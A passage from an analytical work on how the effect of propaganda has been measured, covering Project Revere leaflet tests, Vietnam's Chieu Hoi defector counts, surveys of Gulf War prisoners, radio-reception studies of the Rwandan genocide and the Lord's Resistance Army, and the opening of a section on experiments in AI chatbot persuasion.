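The most serious criticism of Revere is that the team hid its Air Force sponsorship from the public and from other researchers. According to Simpson's *Science of Coercion*, a history of American communication research and psychological warfare, the Air Force classified its sponsorship, and Dodd's early report in *Public Opinion Quarterly* did not mention it. Later accounts by Dodd and De Fleur were more open. The secrecy was also incomplete, since *Newsweek* reported within weeks that an Air Force plane had dropped the Salt Lake City cards.

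Lowery and De Fleur stress that the Air Force set few restrictions and wanted basic research. Simpson replies that the funding required the studies to be about leaflets dropped from the air, which had no substantial civilian use. Both are probably right, since the sociologists could choose their methods and theories but not the medium. The Air Force's choice of medium determined much of what the research would be useful for.

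Simpson also calls Revere "a propaganda project in its own right", because its leaflets stoked fear of Soviet bombers even though many of the towns were beyond the range of even American airliners. He links this to the "bomber gap", the false belief that the Soviet Union was building far more bombers than the United States. But that scare came mainly in the mid-1950s, and the drops ended in 1953. He also infers the fear only from the wording of the leaflets. The eight-town test measured knowledge and returned cards, not fear, so it can't show whether he is right. The researchers should have wanted to know whether the leaflets frightened people, since they were dropping warnings of enemy bombers on towns without notice.

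Friedman also repeats a claim that one of the project's liaison officers belonged to the CIA and that Revere was part of MKUltra, the agency's programme of mind-control experiments. He cites no document for it, and the CIA only began MKUltra in 1953, when Revere was nearly over.

None of the townspeople agreed in advance to take part. *When 35,000 leaflets fell on McCleary*, a local history page, reports that the project dropped about 750,000 leaflets on 35 communities without warning. The leaflet used in the eight towns told readers that they were part of a scientific test, but in Issaquah the researchers pretended to work for a coffee company, and in the pilot towns the interviewers posed as civil defence officials asking how many refugees each household could take in.

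The team did not warn people because a town that knew the leaflets were coming would have looked out for them, and the results would have been of little use for understanding a surprise drop. Researchers who want to measure AI persuasion in ordinary use face the same conflict between natural behaviour and consent. But the team could have kept the drops a surprise and still told the readers of a scholarly journal who was paying, and told a household afterwards that the person it had promised beds to was not a real official.

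## Counting defectors in Vietnam and surrenders in the Gulf War

In Vietnam, officials counted people who left the Viet Cong, the Communist-led insurgents in the South, and went over to the government. Defecting was a much bigger step than mailing one of Project Revere's postcards. But a guerrilla could defect without having seen a leaflet, whereas a postcard could only come from someone who had a leaflet. Some of the people who counted the defectors also stood to gain from a high total.

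### The "Open Arms" amnesty

South Vietnam launched Chieu Hoi, or "Open Arms", in April 1963 at the urging of British and American advisers. *The Chieu Hoi Program in South Vietnam, 1963-1971* (Koch, 1973) is a history of the programme written for RAND, an American research institute. Koch had worked on the programme, took her data from people who ran it, and did not attempt a critical assessment, so the many weaknesses she admits are more persuasive than her praise.

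A defector got amnesty for serving with the insurgents, but not for major crimes he had committed before joining them. He lived at a government centre for 45 to 60 days, often with his family, and received food, clothes and pocket money. He attended political lectures, could learn a trade, and left with a six-month deferment from the draft. He earned a reward if he brought in a weapon or led troops to a hidden store. From 1967 the government also promised jobs that matched a defector's experience, to attract senior insurgents, but most ministries ignored the promise.

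The official definition of a defector covered anyone who had served in the insurgents' military, political or administrative organisations, willingly or not, and who left voluntarily while still able to fight. Troops were supposed to accept anyone who turned himself in and leave the classification to others. Interrogators asked what he knew and tried to judge whether he was genuine, police checked his life story, and the ministry took his fingerprints. He was then counted as military, political or "other", a category that included porters and draft dodgers.

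| Year | Defectors | Of whom military | Official goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 11,248 | no breakdown | none listed |
| 1964 | 5,417 | no breakdown | none listed |
| 1965 | 11,123 | 7,898 | none listed |
| 1966 | 20,242 | 12,897 | none listed |
| 1967 | 27,178 | 17,672 | 45,000 |
| 1968 | 18,171 | 12,569 | 20,000–30,000 |
| 1969 | 47,023 | 28,405 | 20,000, later 33,500 |
| 1970 | 32,565 | 17,092 | 40,000 |
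| 1971 | 20,357 | 10,914 | 25,000 |

These figures from Koch add up to 193,324 people, but few of them were important to the insurgency. Surveys from about 1966 describe the typical defector as a village guerrilla or civilian worker aged 15 to 25, with at most two years of schooling and less than a year in the movement. From 1967 to 1971, only 1,108 of the 145,294 defectors came from the North Vietnamese army, which was doing a growing share of the fighting.

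In *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale*, Carrier and Thomson (1966) studied why men defected, using interviews with former Viet Cong and personnel cards on more than a thousand defectors. According to Koch's summary, most men had several reasons, including hardship, fear of death in combat, ruthless recruiting and homesickness. The amnesty helped by giving them a way to return to their families. The Korean War analysts similarly concluded that messages mainly influenced men who already wanted to leave.

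The Viet Cong had forced many of the defectors to join. Koch reproduces a comparison by Paul Berman in which these defectors had served a median of 7.5 months, against 36 months for volunteers. Part of the gap may reflect only that the Viet Cong turned to forced recruitment later. But if forced recruits did leave sooner, more forced recruitment would itself produce more defectors. Viet Cong recruitment roughly doubled in early 1968, and Koch suggests that some of that year's defectors were these new recruits going home.

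### What inflated the count

By the end of 1964, American advisers thought only 8,000 to 10,000 of the first 16,000 defectors were genuine. That November, some 4,000 insurgents surrendered in one southern province after a propaganda campaign that nobody had told the province's officials about. There was no food or housing ready for them, and most left within a week. If the year's total of 5,417 defectors includes them, they make up about three quarters of it.

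Rewards made the problem worse. In 1967 the government began paying third parties in two provinces for persuading insurgents to defect. In November 1968 it extended the scheme nationwide as part of a campaign that aimed for 5,000 defectors in three months. The reward ranged from 3,000 piastres for a guerrilla, more than a month's food allowance at a centre, to 250,000 for the commander of a military region.

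In the first half of 1969, officials attributed three quarters of defections to these third parties. But many of the supposed persuaders, some of them government officials, had persuaded nobody. Staff at the centres also offered to split the reward with people who had already defected. The government ended the scheme that summer. By then the general view was that it had cost a lot and brought in few extra defectors.

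The programme recorded its highest total in the same year. Koch's table still gives 47,023 defectors for 1969, although officials later reclassified some of them as refugees or forced labourers, or found that they had taken part in false claims for rewards. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to push it up. The programme kept its national goals after Raymond Jones, who headed its American side, told field staff in March 1969 that higher authorities must not set goals for the provinces, because experience had shown this to be "entirely counterproductive".

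Reclassification could also raise the count. In November 1971 the government recorded 3,090 defectors, the most in any month that year, but 2,297 were prisoners of war it had reclassified. Without them the figure is 793, close to the year's low of 754 in September. These men had already stopped fighting, though reclassifying them may have been a sensible step towards reconciliation.

Some people defected more than once. A man who went home might be forced back into the Viet Cong and then defect again. In May 1967 CORDS, the American agency that supported the programme, complained that there was no adequate system for tracking defectors after they left the centres, and there was no automated one until late 1971. Infiltrators were probably a smaller problem. An intensive check in 1968 and 1969 found little sign of them, although Koch reports indications in 1971 that false defectors had helped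 the Viet Cong overrun government outposts.

### Defections followed the war

Defections rose and fell with the course of the war, so even a perfect count of genuine defectors would not have shown how many had responded to a message. In the first quarter of 1967, 10,603 people defected, but only 2,541 did in the same quarter of 1968, when the Communists launched a nationwide offensive at Tet, the Vietnamese new year. The total rose again as the offensive failed and the government moved into areas that the Viet Cong had held.

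Programme staff knew that many people defected when an area suddenly changed hands, and that the rate then fell as willing people ran out. This made the count hard to use as a test, because officials could treat a rise as success and a fall as the result of earlier success. Koch attributes part of the 1971 decline to earlier success. She may be right, but the count would also have fallen if the programme had stopped working.

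The effect of the Tet leaflet campaigns is hard to separate from the effect of the holiday. In January 1966, aircraft dropped 132 million leaflets in two days, and 2,336 people defected over the next three weeks. But Tet is the traditional time for family reunions, so more guerrillas than usual were probably going home anyway. The staff could have separated the two effects by leaving some districts out of the drop for comparison.

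Koch calls the safe-conduct pass the most effective leaflet because defectors mentioned it most often. She also reports that after one battle, 90% of the Viet Cong whom troops could search, whether dead, wounded or captured, were carrying such leaflets. Analysts in Korea lacked this sort of evidence about men who did not surrender. It weakens the case for the pass, because these men kept fighting despite having it. If passes were as common among fighters elsewhere, defectors could hardly have been much more likely to carry one.

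### The case for the programme

The programme's defenders could reasonably say that it was cheap. Koch puts the cost per defector at $14 in the early years and about $350 in 1969. Dividing the whole budget by the number of defectors gives higher figures: $364 in 1967, $1,260 in 1968, $606 in 1969 and $396 in 1970. These averages still understate the cost of each real defection the programme caused, because they count false defectors and people who would have deserted anyway. If only one in five of the 1969 defectors left because of the programme, each of those defections cost about $3,030, which was probably still a good price by the standards of that war.

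Another argument was that defections saved allied lives. About one fighter defected in 1967 for every five the allies killed or captured, and by one estimate, eliminating the defectors in battle would have led to more than 3,000 allied deaths. That assumes each defector would otherwise have fought on and been as dangerous as the average enemy soldier. For village guerrillas with a few months' service, 3,000 looks more like an upper limit.

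The intelligence defectors brought is a stronger argument for the programme, because the allies could check much of it. Defectors handed in about 25,000 weapons from 1967 to 1970 and led troops to hidden rockets around Saigon. In April 1968 one of them, Tran Van Dac, revealed the plans for an offensive the following month. Ogden Williams, who had run the American side of the programme, thought this alone justified its entire cost in 1968. Nobody can know what the offensive would have achieved as a surprise, but the example shows how little the headcount measured, since it counted Tran Van Dac the same as a porter.

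The Viet Cong's own records also suggest that the programme worked. In April 1971 one of their regional headquarters reported that half the local guerrillas in some districts had gone over to the government, and that many of its people read and kept enemy leaflets. This report is better evidence than a defector's interview because its writers were not trying to please an American. However, they did have a reason to blame enemy propaganda for losses that might otherwise have reflected badly on their own leadership.

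Konrad Kellen, another RAND analyst, thought defections were never numerous enough to affect the enemy seriously. On paper, the fighters who defected in 1969 equalled 20% of the Viet Cong's estimated armed strength, which would have been a serious loss. But estimated strength stayed at 140,000 from 1969 to 1971, even though recruitment had fallen sharply. Koch warns that the figures for losses, recruitment and strength can't be combined, because analysts estimated them separately. We therefore can't use them to tell whether Kellen was right.

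### The survey of Iraqi prisoners

In January 1991 an American-led coalition began bombing the Iraqi army, which had occupied Kuwait. The coalition attacked on the ground in late February, and some 87,000 Iraqi soldiers surrendered. According to an often-repeated statistic, about 98% of Iraqi prisoners had seen a leaflet and 70% said leaflets had influenced their decision to surrender. People usually quote the statistic without a sample size, a date or the wording of the question, and its first report is hard to find. It most likely comes from the 13th Psychological Operations Battalion, whose job included testing leaflets on prisoners.

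Its commander describes that work in a memoir, *The 13th Psychological Operations Battalion (EPW)* (Noll, 1993). He says he could take no more than 32 of his own soldiers to Saudi Arabia. They worked in four camps that eventually held about 70,000 men. Before the war, a search for reservists qualified in Arabic had found just one, who had trained 16 years earlier. Saudis and Kuwaitis later served as interpreters, so an Iraqi soldier often had to give his opinion of coalition leaflets in front of a member of a coalition army.

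The timing of the interviews also mattered. The first prisoners reached the American camps on 20 January, and until the beginning of February all of them had come over voluntarily. A survey from those weeks would have covered only defectors, while one from March would have included many men whom the ground attack had overrun. The 70% would be much more surprising if it came from the later survey.

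The interviewers had other duties that made honest answers less likely. They helped the guards to control the camps, and ran film shows that they could cancel if prisoners misbehaved. They also played messages meant to win approval for coalition policy, along with recordings from Voice of the Gulf, the coalition's propaganda radio station, so a prisoner who said he had heard the station might have heard it only in the camp. Noll was delighted that the Iraqis would tell his men almost anything they asked, but prisoners so eager to help were poor judges of the coalition's leaflets.

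Prisoners could still help improve the leaflets. One told the battalion that Iraqi soldiers would not touch leaflets with a red border, because they had orders not to handle anything red. The Americans changed the colour. Herz's team had chosen red for the German surrender pass, so a lesson from one army's prisoners could be wrong for another army. Noll says the leaflets became effective after the change, but he does not compare surrenders before and after it.

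He had an interest in the answer, because he states that he wrote the memoir to ensure that the army kept his battalion, and Colonel Layton Dunbar, who commanded the leaflet campaign, rated his performance. Dunbar later told The Independent that the leaflets had been extremely effective, citing captured soldiers among his sources. According to the newspaper, the 87,000 surrenders gave his belief some justification.

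### From a total to an effect

Psywarrior's *Gulf War Facts on the Effectiveness of PSYOP* reports that 17,000 Iraqis defected, 44% of the army deserted and nearly 87,000 men surrendered. *PSYOP in Desert Shield Storm and Urban Freedom* gives the same numbers but says that messages persuaded all these men. In persuasion rate terms, this means that nobody would have deserted or surrendered without a message. As a new war with Iraq began, the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported a claim that tens of thousands of Iraqis who surrendered in 1991 had cited propaganda as an influence. Noll's small teams could hardly have asked that many, so someone had probably multiplied a percentage from a sample by the total number of prisoners.

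Reports from combat units were more varied. In declassified army papers on GulfLINK (1996), a US government site, one unit calls the campaign very successful because every prisoner had a leaflet. Another says it cannot evaluate the campaign, although loudspeakers had helped get Iraqis out of foxholes in a few cases. The second answer is better, because having a leaflet shows only that it reached the prisoner. Psywarrior's *Leaflets of Operation Desert Shield* mentions a prisoner who reportedly had 345 leaflets, although Iraqi soldiers faced the death penalty for possessing even one.

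The Iraqis had other strong reasons to surrender. The coalition had bombed them for more than five weeks before the ground attack, and many were in desperate physical condition when they reached the camps. At one point the Americans fed them German rations containing pork, which Islam forbids, without telling them. When Red Cross staff revealed this, prisoners said they were hungry enough to eat the rations anyway. An Iraqi division commander whom Noll quotes said leaflets about plentiful food and water had caused soldiers to desert. That is believable, but such leaflets would have had little effect on a well-fed army.

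The coalition deliberately combined its messages with bombing. A U.S. Air Force historical study notes that American forces often warned Iraqi troops that they were about to be bombed and then bombed them, which made the next warning more credible. This was probably good tactics. Because the Americans did not warn every unit, analysts might have estimated what the warnings added by comparing desertions from warned units with desertions from similar unwarned units under equally heavy bombing. They would have had to include men who deserted and went home, since interviews in prison camps could not reach them.

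### Output and change in Afghanistan

Military planners now separate measures of performance, which record what a campaign put out, from measures of effectiveness, which record whether the audience changed. Mother Jones' *Conquering Minds* (1996) reports 29 million leaflets for the Gulf War, and aircraft dropped 713 million on Vietnam in March 1969. Both figures are measures of performance, as is the number of posts in a covert AI influence campaign.

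Even the amount of propaganda delivered can be hard to establish. In January 1968 Barry Zorthian, who directed American propaganda policy in Vietnam, complained that field records of leaflets dropped, loudspeaker flights and families contacted were practically non-existent. Without them, nobody could compare places that had received many messages with those that had received few.

The distinction between the two kinds of measure is useful, but a measure of effectiveness still needs a counterfactual, which here means an estimate of how many people would have defected or surrendered without the persuasion. Counts of defectors and surrenders measure change, but either can rise because of hunger, an offensive or a reward scheme.

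RAND met this difficulty again in Afghanistan. Its 2012 review for the US Marine Corps, *U.S. Military Information Operations in Afghanistan* by Arturo Munoz, covers 2001 to 2010. Munoz looked mainly at how well American messages suited their audiences, above all the Pashtuns, from whom the Taliban drew most of their support. He found that face-to-face communication had been the most successful method, and that the Americans had failed to counter Taliban propaganda about civilian casualties. He concluded that the campaign had failed if its aim was to bring most people in contested areas firmly onto the Afghan government's side.

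A review like this can show that messages were badly suited to Pashtuns and that the campaign missed its overall aim, but not how much the messages achieved, because support for the government might have been even lower without them. The finding about face-to-face meetings is plausible, since an officer can answer village elders' objections in a meeting but not through a leaflet. But meetings were easiest to hold where the elders were already willing to talk. To find out whether the meetings won people over, the Americans would have had to list villages where meetings were possible, choose at random which to visit first, and compare what people did in the visited and unvisited villages before visiting the rest.

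## Radio reception as a natural experiment in Germany, Rwanda and central Africa

In Rwanda in 1994, ridges often blocked the signal of the radio station that called for the killing of the Tutsi, leaving some villages without reception while similar ones nearby could hear it. This is a natural experiment, in which chance or geography, not a researcher, decides who is exposed. Economists and political scientists have used hills to find control groups for broadcasts that ended years earlier, and researchers could use the staggered release of AI systems in a similar way.

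### How a hill creates a control group

Simply comparing places with and without reception would be misleading, because broadcasters choose where to put their transmitters. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) in Rwanda had its main transmitter on a mountain in the north-west, where the Hutu extremists behind the station had their political base. Fewer Tutsi lived in the north, and Tutsi-led rebels stopped the killing sooner there because they advanced from that direction. Reception was therefore better where there would have been less violence anyway, which would tend to hide any effect of the station.

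In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), Yanagizawa-Drott adapted a method that Benjamin Olken had used to study television and radio in Indonesian villages. He used a radio engineering model that predicts signal strength from a transmitter's position, height and power and a digital map of the terrain. With it he estimated whether an ordinary receiver would pick up the station in each 90-metre square of Rwanda, then calculated the share of each village's area that had reception.

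A radio signal weakens with distance and behind hills. Broadcasters choose where to put their transmitters, so places near one may differ from places far away in ways that also affect behaviour. Researchers therefore remove the influence of distance statistically, some by controlling for the signal each place would get if no terrain were in the way. Yanagizawa-Drott controlled for distance itself, and for the height and unevenness of each village's land, since people on high ground may live differently from people in valleys. He also compared villages only with others in the same commune, a district with about eight villages in his data. The remaining differences in reception come largely from hills between the village and the transmitter.

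His main equation, without the subscripts for village and commune, is

log(h) = βr + X′π + γ + ε

- h is the number of people from the village's court records whom prosecutors accused of violence in the genocide, plus one, because zero has no logarithm.
- r is the share of the village's area with reception, from 0 to 1.
- β is the effect of going from no reception to full reception.
- X is the list of controls, such as distance and altitude, and π is the list of their coefficients, so X′π is their combined influence.
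- γ is a baseline level of violence for the commune, which all its villages share.
- ε is everything else that made a village more or less violent.

Because the outcome is a logarithm, β describes a proportional change. If β is 0.5, full reception multiplies the number of people prosecuted by e^0.5, or about 1.65, which is a 65% increase.

β measures the effect of the radio only if r is unrelated to ε once the controls are in place. In other words, the hills in between must affect behaviour only through the radio. That isn't guaranteed. A ridge that blocks a signal from a town may also make it harder for armed men to arrive from there. Yanagizawa-Drott checked whether reception was related to a village's population, the direction of its slope, or its distance from roads, towns and the border, and found no significant relationship. This is reassuring, but he could only check what someone had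 measured.

### Nazi radio and medals for bravery

Wartime polls of prisoners could not settle whether German soldiers fought for their comrades, as Shils and Janowitz argued, or for Nazi ideology. Instead of polling soldiers, Barber and Miller (2019), in *Propaganda and Combat Motivation*, combined records of their performance with estimates of how well Nazi radio could have reached them. Men with higher potential exposure were more likely to win decorations for valour. The link remained after Barber and Miller controlled for the men's social background, features of their home districts such as urbanisation, and indirect measures of how much combat they saw.

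The radio studies provide evidence about behaviour, unlike the US Army's film experiments. The two sets of results don't really conflict, because one film is very little exposure compared with years of radio.

Medals are the weak point, because a soldier gets one only if he sees action, someone notices what he does and an officer puts him forward. Controlling for combat helps only with the first condition. If officers favoured keen Nazis, men could have won medals because radio changed how they talked rather than how they fought. German divisions also tended to recruit from particular regions, so if a division gave out medals generously, radio reception in its home region could look important. And Shils and Janowitz were explaining why ordinary units held together, which medals for individual bravery measure only indirectly.

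Barber and Miller's result makes it harder to dismiss ideology as a motive for German soldiers. It is weaker evidence that propaganda made the German army as a whole fight harder, and it can't show whether the speeches, the news or other programmes were responsible.

### RTLM and the Rwandan genocide

Between 500,000 and one million people died in the Rwandan genocide. RTLM began broadcasting in July 1993 and quickly became the country's most popular station. After the president was assassinated in April 1994, it became in effect the voice of the extremists who seized power. Its broadcasters called Tutsi cockroaches, urged Hutu to kill them and made it clear that nobody would punish the killers.

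Yanagizawa-Drott had usable data on 1,065 of Rwanda's 1,513 villages. He measured participation by prosecutions in the *gacaca* courts, local courts that the government set up in 2001. Across the country, these courts prosecuted about 77,000 people as organisers or members of militias and similar groups, which he called militia violence, and about 433,000 for violence outside such groups, which he called individual violence.

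His estimate of β for both kinds together is 0.526, with a standard error of 0.242. Full reception would therefore have raised participation by 69%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 172%. But the average village had reception in only 18.5% of its area, and only about one in ten had it in half or more. A more typical difference in reception between villages, 22.5 percentage points, corresponds to a 12–13% increase in participation.

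Villages with good reception of any station might have differed from other villages. To test this, Yanagizawa-Drott ran the same analysis for the government's Radio Rwanda, which was much less extreme. The estimate was close to zero (−0.004), but the standard error was 0.275, so the confidence interval includes effects nearly as large as RTLM's. The comparison gives no sign that radio in general increased violence, but it cannot rule this out.

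Prosecutions are also an imperfect record of who took part. If RTLM's broadcasts led to more killing, fewer witnesses may have survived to accuse anyone, which would hide part of the effect. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore also used a household survey from 1999–2000, in which women reported how many of their children had died. Mortality was higher where RTLM's reception was better, but only among families who had lived in the same village during the genocide. The survey is useful separate evidence, although it could not distinguish murder from disease and missed mothers who had died.

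### Violence that crossed village boundaries

A spillover occurs when a message changes the behaviour of people who didn't receive it, which makes them a less reliable control group. If a militia from a village with radio reception recruited men in a nearby village without it, violence would rise in both, and comparing the two would understate the radio's effect. If the militia only moved its attacks from one village to the other, the comparison could overstate the effect.

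Yanagizawa-Drott tested for spillovers by adding to his regression the share of the population with reception in other villages within 10 kilometres. For militia violence, the coefficient on this share was 2.04, with a standard error of 0.771, compared with 0.505 for reception in the village itself. The coefficient for surrounding villages is larger mainly because far more people lived in them, about 96,600 on average compared with fewer than 5,000 in the village. Per person reached, reception in surrounding villages had about a fifth of the effect of reception in the village itself. He found no evidence of an effect from villages 10 to 20 kilometres away, and no clear spillovers in individual violence.

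This fits perpetrators' own accounts. Straus, a political scientist who interviewed 210 of them, found that a core of local leaders and young toughs went round their communities recruiting other men. Perpetrators interviewed by the journalist Jean Hatzfeld described militia reinforcements arriving from neighbouring hills. But the spillover estimate relies on very little of the variation in nearby reception. The commune baselines and other variables already account for about 96% of it, so hills can account for only the remaining 4% or so.

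Yanagizawa-Drott used these coefficients to calculate what would have happened without RTLM. He attributed about 50,700 of the 510,000 prosecuted participants, or 10%, to the station. About 22,400 of them were in the militia category, roughly 6,000 through direct effects and the rest through spillovers. His separate figure of about 50,000 deaths assumes that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which he calls speculative.

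The total is very uncertain. The spread of his simulations implies a 95% range of very roughly 9,000 to 93,000 participants. More than half of the total comes from individual violence, for which the 95% interval around the estimated effect includes zero.

### Reception and listening

The lawyer and researcher Gordon Danning objects that radio reception is a poor measure of who heard the broadcasts. In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018), he points out that 34% of Rwandan households owned a radio, but only about 20% of the population had reception by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure. People listened in bars and in neighbours' houses. Many farmed on slopes, where the signal was better than in the valleys. One militia member spent his mornings listening to a radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard.

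Danning is probably right that listening varied less from village to village than reception did. But this usually makes an effect look smaller, as leaflets drifting into a control regiment would, so it can't easily explain why Yanagizawa-Drott found a positive effect. The objection would invalidate his finding only if people in villages without reception listened as much as everyone else, because β would then have to reflect chance or something other than RTLM. Yanagizawa-Drott had no listening figures to rule this out, and he presented his result as the effect of coverage.

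Danning also tested whether reception helps to predict violence. He repeatedly fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three quarters of the villages and used it to predict participation in the rest. The model correctly identified which of two villages had more participants 64.4% of the time with the reception variable and 64.5% of the time without it.

This is a weak test of a modest effect. The number of people prosecuted varied enormously between villages, for many reasons. Even if Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is right, reception accounts for well under 1% of the variation that the other variables leave unexplained, so dropping it would hardly change the ranking. In *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, written for FIRE, the free-speech group that employed him, Danning accepts that the result does not prove the broadcasts had no effect. He still infers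 that reception is unlikely to have caused violence, but the test is too weak to support that.

He gives better advice for future studies, recommending that they use changes in reception over time, because people can walk to a hill with a good signal but can't move to another day. Elsewhere in the article, he mentions a study of wartime Italy by Stefano Gagliarducci and colleagues, who found that differences in BBC reception caused by sunspot activity were associated with differences in resistance activity.

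### Did radio start the killing or spread it?

The most serious challenge comes from *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (2024), in which Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton measured both RTLM's coverage and participation more accurately than earlier researchers had. They found that violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas with coverage, but that coverage had no significant association with how many people took part. They suggest that broadcasts helped create a critical mass of people who started the genocide locally.

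An earlier study by Nyseth Nzitatira, published under the name Nyseth Brehm, also found no significant link between coverage and the level of killing. It is less persuasive because it compared whole communes, which discards the differences within communes that Yanagizawa-Drott relied on and brings back the problem of where RTLM put its transmitters. The 2024 result is harder to dismiss. A null result doesn't show that radio had no effect on participation, but the 10% estimate now looks fragile, while the evidence that radio affected when the violence began looks stronger.

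Both findings could be true if RTLM mainly made killing happen sooner. Many men who joined in the first days might otherwise have joined a week later, once a militia or an official reached them. Leaflets in Korea may also have changed only when routed soldiers surrendered, but in Rwanda a delay of a few days could have given a family time to flee.

Straus had reached a similar view without a signal map. In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), he used his interviews and the timing and content of broadcasts to argue that RTLM was not a primary cause of the genocide. The most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. But he thought radio had spurred on some hardliners and helped coordinate local elites, and in a draft of the paper he called its impact "marginal but real". In the 2019 version, he added that broadcasts had instigated some attacks, particularly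 in and around the capital.

The convicted killers he interviewed might have blamed the radio to excuse themselves, or forgotten how much it had influenced the neighbours who recruited them. Interviews were still the better way to find out how recruitment worked. Yanagizawa-Drott needed them to interpret his spillovers, because his regression shows only that militia violence rose near places with reception.

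### Calling fighters home in central Africa

The third case is closer to a surrender leaflet. Joseph Kony formed the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) in northern Uganda in the late 1980s and filled its ranks by abducting children. Uganda offered LRA fighters an amnesty in 2000, but many were afraid to go home. Two local radio stations began "Come Home" programmes, in which parents told their children they would be welcome home and former fighters described how well people had treated them. After a military offensive in 2008 scattered the LRA across Congo, South Sudan and the Central African Republic, the United Nations and the American charity Invisible Children helped build and expand stations there.

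Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020), in *The Reach of Radio*, studied these broadcasts from 2008 to 2015. They divided the region into squares 14 kilometres across and estimated how much defection messaging people in each square could receive each year. Like the Rwanda study, theirs used differences in reception caused by hills blocking the signal. They could also compare each square before and after a station reached it, which removes the influence of the square's unchanging features. Where signals from several stations happened to overlap, they could compare heavier exposure with lighter exposure.

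Researchers found that the radio messages increased defections from the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) and reduced deaths. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Rebel radio* (2020), an extra 20 minutes of messages a day reduced attacks on civilians and clashes with security forces by 1%. Over the whole period, the broadcasts accounted for 297 of the 2,073 people who returned from the LRA, or 14%, and prevented about 1,151 deaths.

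Earlier versions of the study had larger totals. In their 2018 working paper, Armand and colleagues attributed 520 of the same 2,073 returns (25%) to the broadcasts and estimated that the broadcasts had prevented 2,222 to 2,586 deaths. An abstract of *The Reach of Radio* (2017) reported that the LRA responded to its losses by abducting more people, but in the 2018 paper the effect on abductions was not statistically significant. The main conclusion stayed the same in every version, but the totals fell by about half between the last two, so 297 and 1,151 are best treated as rough figures.

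The messaging campaign worked with military forces, according to *Encouraging Rebel Demobilization by Radio in Uganda and the D.R. Congo* (2016), so soldiers might have arrived at about the same time as a radio signal and affected the results. Armand and colleagues controlled for increased military activity, mobile phone coverage and ordinary radio. They also placed imaginary stations at random on the map and, as expected, found that these had no effect.

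The second problem is that rebels move. A fighter might hear his mother on the radio in one square and give himself up in another, which could make the broadcasts look less effective than they were. Or his commander might keep the group away from areas with good reception, which would reduce violence there and increase it elsewhere. That could make the broadcasts look more effective than they were.

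Even with these doubts, the estimate is much better evidence than returnees' own accounts. In a 2013 study by Invisible Children, 89% of returnees said that defection messages had been influential in their decision to escape. But the charity had supported the campaign it was asking about, and it could survey only people who had left. The Eighth Army's surveys of prisoners in Korea had the same faults and produced similarly high figures.

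The 14%, by contrast, is an estimate of the share of returnees who would not have returned without the messages. It may be too low for the campaign as a whole, because men in places without reception were not a clean control group. When Armand and colleagues surveyed former fighters in northern Congo, more than 95% had heard the messages or been told about them by other members. If the same share of all returnees had been exposed, the reverse persuasion rate would be about 15%, or roughly one in seven exposed returnees.

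### Which message worked, and on whom?

None of these comparisons can separate the effects of different messages on the same station, because any village that could receive one message could receive them all. RTLM's broadcasters encouraged hatred, threatened Hutu who refused to take part, told listeners that they could take Tutsi property, and sometimes told killers where to find particular people. A government deciding what to jam or answer would want to know whether listeners had changed their beliefs about the Tutsi or had only learned that killing them would go unpunished.

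The broadcasts to LRA fighters mixed practical instructions with emotional appeals. German prisoners had valued clear instructions on how to surrender, and frightened LRA fighters may have needed them just as much, but a mother's voice might have mattered more. Armand told the AEA that the question of which messages influence people still needed research. Stations could have helped by randomising the type of message they broadcast each week, though returnees might have taken months to reach safety, which would have made it harder to link their return to a particular message.

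In Rwanda, the effect of RTLM was about half as large in communes where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six points higher. Schooling could instead have strengthened the effect, since Rwandan schools had taught ethnic stereotypes. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers. But hills affected who could hear the station, not who had gone to school, so some other difference between the communes could explain the result.

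Prior beliefs seem to matter too. Danning cites research by Maja Adena and colleagues finding that Nazi radio increased denunciations of Jews where antisemitism had historically been strong but reduced them where it had been weak. An average across Germany would have hidden this difference. *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, a post on the political science blog Good Authority, makes the related point that an average effect cannot disprove Straus's view that the broadcasts in Rwanda mattered only within a wider context of violence. Comparing areas by reception shows what RTLM added during a civil war and a genocide that the state was organising, but not what the same broadcasts would have done in peacetime.

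The messages' effect on the LRA depended partly on crop prices. It was larger when cotton prices rose and smaller when groundnut prices rose. Higher cotton prices may have given fighters better prospects at home, while higher groundnut prices may have made looting more worthwhile, but Armand and colleagues could not determine the reason.

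## AI conversations that ask for signatures and donations

Economists who studied radio could find a control group where hills blocked the signal, but they could not choose what each listener heard. Researchers who study persuasion by AI chatbots can make that choice by assigning each person at random to a chatbot with particular instructions, and they keep a record of the whole conversation.

The largest experiments of 2025 measured attitudes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The models did best when told to use facts and evidence, moving people 10.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with 8.3 points when told simply to be as persuasive as possible. (A shift of 10 points doesn't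 mean that 10% of people changed sides, since everyone may have moved a little.) Instructions that led models to make more checkable claims also made them more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The extra claims were often wrong. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the number of claims seems to have mattered more than their falsehood.

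Hause Lin and colleagues found that facts also worked well in election campaigns. Their chatbots moved people about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale towards Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 US presidential election (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Roughly a third of that effect remained a month later. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports shifts of up to 10 points among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland. These figures measure what people said about candidates. A voter can move several points towards a candidate and still vote for the other one or stay at home.

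### Asking for a real signature

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether a conversation with an AI could get people to act. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. They ran one experiment in September 2025 and another in March 2026, collecting 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults, so about 3,200 responses came from people who had already taken part.

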